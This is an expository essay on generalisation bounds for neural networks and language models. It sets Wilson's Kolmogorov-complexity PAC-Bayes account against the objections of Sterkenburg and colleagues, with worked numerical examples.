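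Bounds for language models can still be far from the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts features in a model's internal activity instead of parameters. With a calibration set of 200,000, its bound for GPT-2 Small was 14.84 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens. The measured loss was 7.37 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 165. With a calibration set of 32,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because guessing equally among all tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits. The bounds for the larger Gemma-2B were lower, at 13.60 and 15.42 bits, even though its guessing loss was higher, at 17.97 bits.

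The prior matters most when data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes to the choice of a prompt, without changing the model. If all prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 have equal weight, each takes about 312 bits to encode. With 100 examples, the weighted bound then adds more than 1 to the training error, so it is vacuous. If the prior gives a sensible prompt a code length of 40 bits, the added term falls to 0.39. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends non-vacuous bounds to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

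### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson concludes from results like these that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In this view, a learner with an unlimited set of hypotheses can still generalise if it softly prefers simple ones among those that fit the data equally well, so it was a mistake to look for a restriction on the set.

Wilson's main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of $x$. It can fit noise, but if the data lie on a straight line, that line is the fit with the smallest penalty. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of order 15 with an unpenalised one of the same order and with a quadratic, on three problems of different complexity and a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial was as good as or better than both others throughout. The experiment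 with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels can also be reproduced with Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. They fit every label, while test accuracy declines gradually as more labels are corrupted.

To turn the preference into a guarantee, Wilson uses weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a hypothesis. Nobody can compute this length in general, but it is at most the size of a compressed file containing the trained network, plus a constant for the code that reads the file. For a file of $b$ bits, the $\ln(1/P(h))$ term in the weighted bound is at most $b\ln2+2\ln b$, apart from the constant.

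The file must be very small for the bound to be useful. For a network that makes no errors on 50,000 training images, the bound guarantees an error of at most 20 per cent on new images only if the file is no larger than about 5,740 bits, or 720 bytes. The weights of Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network take up 6.6 million bytes at 32 bits each. If the network fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes, the file needs about 166,000 bits, or 21,000 bytes, however good the compression, and the weighted bound then exceeds 1. The bound therefore separates real from random labels only if somebody finds a very short description of the network trained on real labels. Sharper forms of the bound allow somewhat larger files.

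Wilson also doubts that the optimiser is the main source of the preference for simple solutions. In experiments by other researchers, full-batch gradient descent generalised nearly as well as SGD, and even drawing weights at random until a network fitted the data gave competitive results. Wilson's explanation is that simple solutions occupy far more of the parameter space than complicated ones, increasingly so as networks grow. Neyshabur and colleagues had instead concluded that most parameter settings with zero training error generalise badly and that optimisation must avoid them. The experiments do not settle the question for large networks, because random search is practical only on small problems and full-batch gradient descent is still an optimiser. If Wilson is right, the limits on which solutions SGD can reach matter much less than the idea of effective capacity suggested. Wilson accepts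 that it is still unclear why larger networks have a stronger preference for simple solutions.

### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that such a preference explains generalisation. Classical theorems link a small generalisation gap to a simple class of functions, meaning one with low capacity. The newer accounts call a single function simple, for example because it is smooth, has a small norm or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking this kind of simplicity to generalisation. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

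A class of hypotheses can be simple even when each hypothesis in it is complex. For example, ten arbitrary labellings of the numbers from 1 to a million each take about a million bits to write down, but a class that contains only these ten has very low capacity. With 1,000 examples, the weighted bound limits the gap to about 0.05 for all ten. This guarantee depends on the small number of hypotheses, and would be the same if each were easy to describe.

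A single function's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it. An encoding that gives one function a short description can give another a long one. Classical capacity is independent of the encoding, because the set of labellings a class can produce is the same however its hypotheses are written.

Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the classical guarantee does not assume that the world is simple. If a low-capacity class does not suit the problem, the training error will be high, but the gap between training and test error will still be small. A learner that always fits its training data has low training error even when it suits the problem badly. Its success depends on whether the function it prefers suits the particular problem.

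### Whether a prior closes the gap

The weighted bound seems to be a direct counterexample, since it gives a separate guarantee for each hypothesis and is valid for any prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data have high prior weight, and they regard this condition as an assumption about the learning problem. They note that Lotfi and co-authors justify this assumption by pointing to the structure in real datasets.

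This reply is right about what makes the bound small, but a guarantee for a trained network does not need the assumption. In the example with a million numbers, the bound of 1.7 per cent requires only independent examples and a prior fixed in advance, so it is valid whether or not thresholds are common in the world. Once training has found a hypothesis that fits the data and has high prior probability, we have observed that the prior matches the data. A prior therefore does supply a theorem about single functions.

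However, the theorem's guarantee comes from committing to a hypothesis before seeing the data, whether or not that hypothesis is simple. Suppose that even numbers are labelled plus and odd numbers minus. This rule is as easy to state as any threshold, but under the same prior, fitting 1,000 examples of it takes 1,001 bits. The learner fits them all and guesses on almost all the remaining numbers. If the prior had given half its weight to the even–odd rule, fitting the examples would have taken about one bit.

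Wilson's use of Kolmogorov complexity partly answers this objection. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by no more than the length of a translator between the two languages. Wilson puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But it matters for CIFAR-10, one of the datasets on which the debate began, because the 20 per cent guarantee allows only about 720 bytes for the whole description. Adding a translator of 1,000 bytes would weaken the guarantee from 20 to 31 per cent.

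Classical theory also leaves part of the explanation open, since no theorem ensures that a simple class contains a good hypothesis. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this. Classical and data-dependent guarantees differ in when they become available. A class of thresholds has a small gap between training and test error whatever the labels, so its guarantee is available before training. A learner that can fit any labels has a guarantee only after training, and only if the hypothesis it learns has low complexity. On random labels, the threshold class has a high training error, while the bound for the more flexible learner is vacuous.

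Existing bounds also do not cover every learner that generalises. Replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$ makes the weighted bound hold in both directions, so Nagarajan and Kolter's result for bounds that assign each hypothesis its own value applies to it. For most training sets, their linear classifier therefore has a nearly vacuous bound under any fixed prior. This counts against Wilson's claim that established bounds are enough, at least without a surrogate that discards the noise stored in the weights. By Gastpar and colleagues' theorems, no prior makes the bound tight for every algorithm and distribution.

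Sterkenburg and colleagues also note that the weighted bound is a form of structural risk minimisation, an established method that accepts some training errors in return for a simpler hypothesis. Networks that fit every label do not make this trade-off. The bound can still certify the hypothesis they return, because its prior need not match the learner's preferences. But for the same reason, a small bound does not show that training favours simple functions. That requires separate evidence, such as Arpit and colleagues' finding that networks learn shared patterns before noise.

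The remaining question is why the functions that networks favour suit the data people train them on. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the general claim that the world is simple can explain this, and consider narrower explanations. People may collect and organise data in ways that make simple patterns available, or particular kinds of data may have a structure that networks are good at finding. Robert Batterman and James Woodward propose the second explanation for photographs, whose pixels have characteristic correlations at many scales. Damien Teney and co-authors found that the preference built into standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables.
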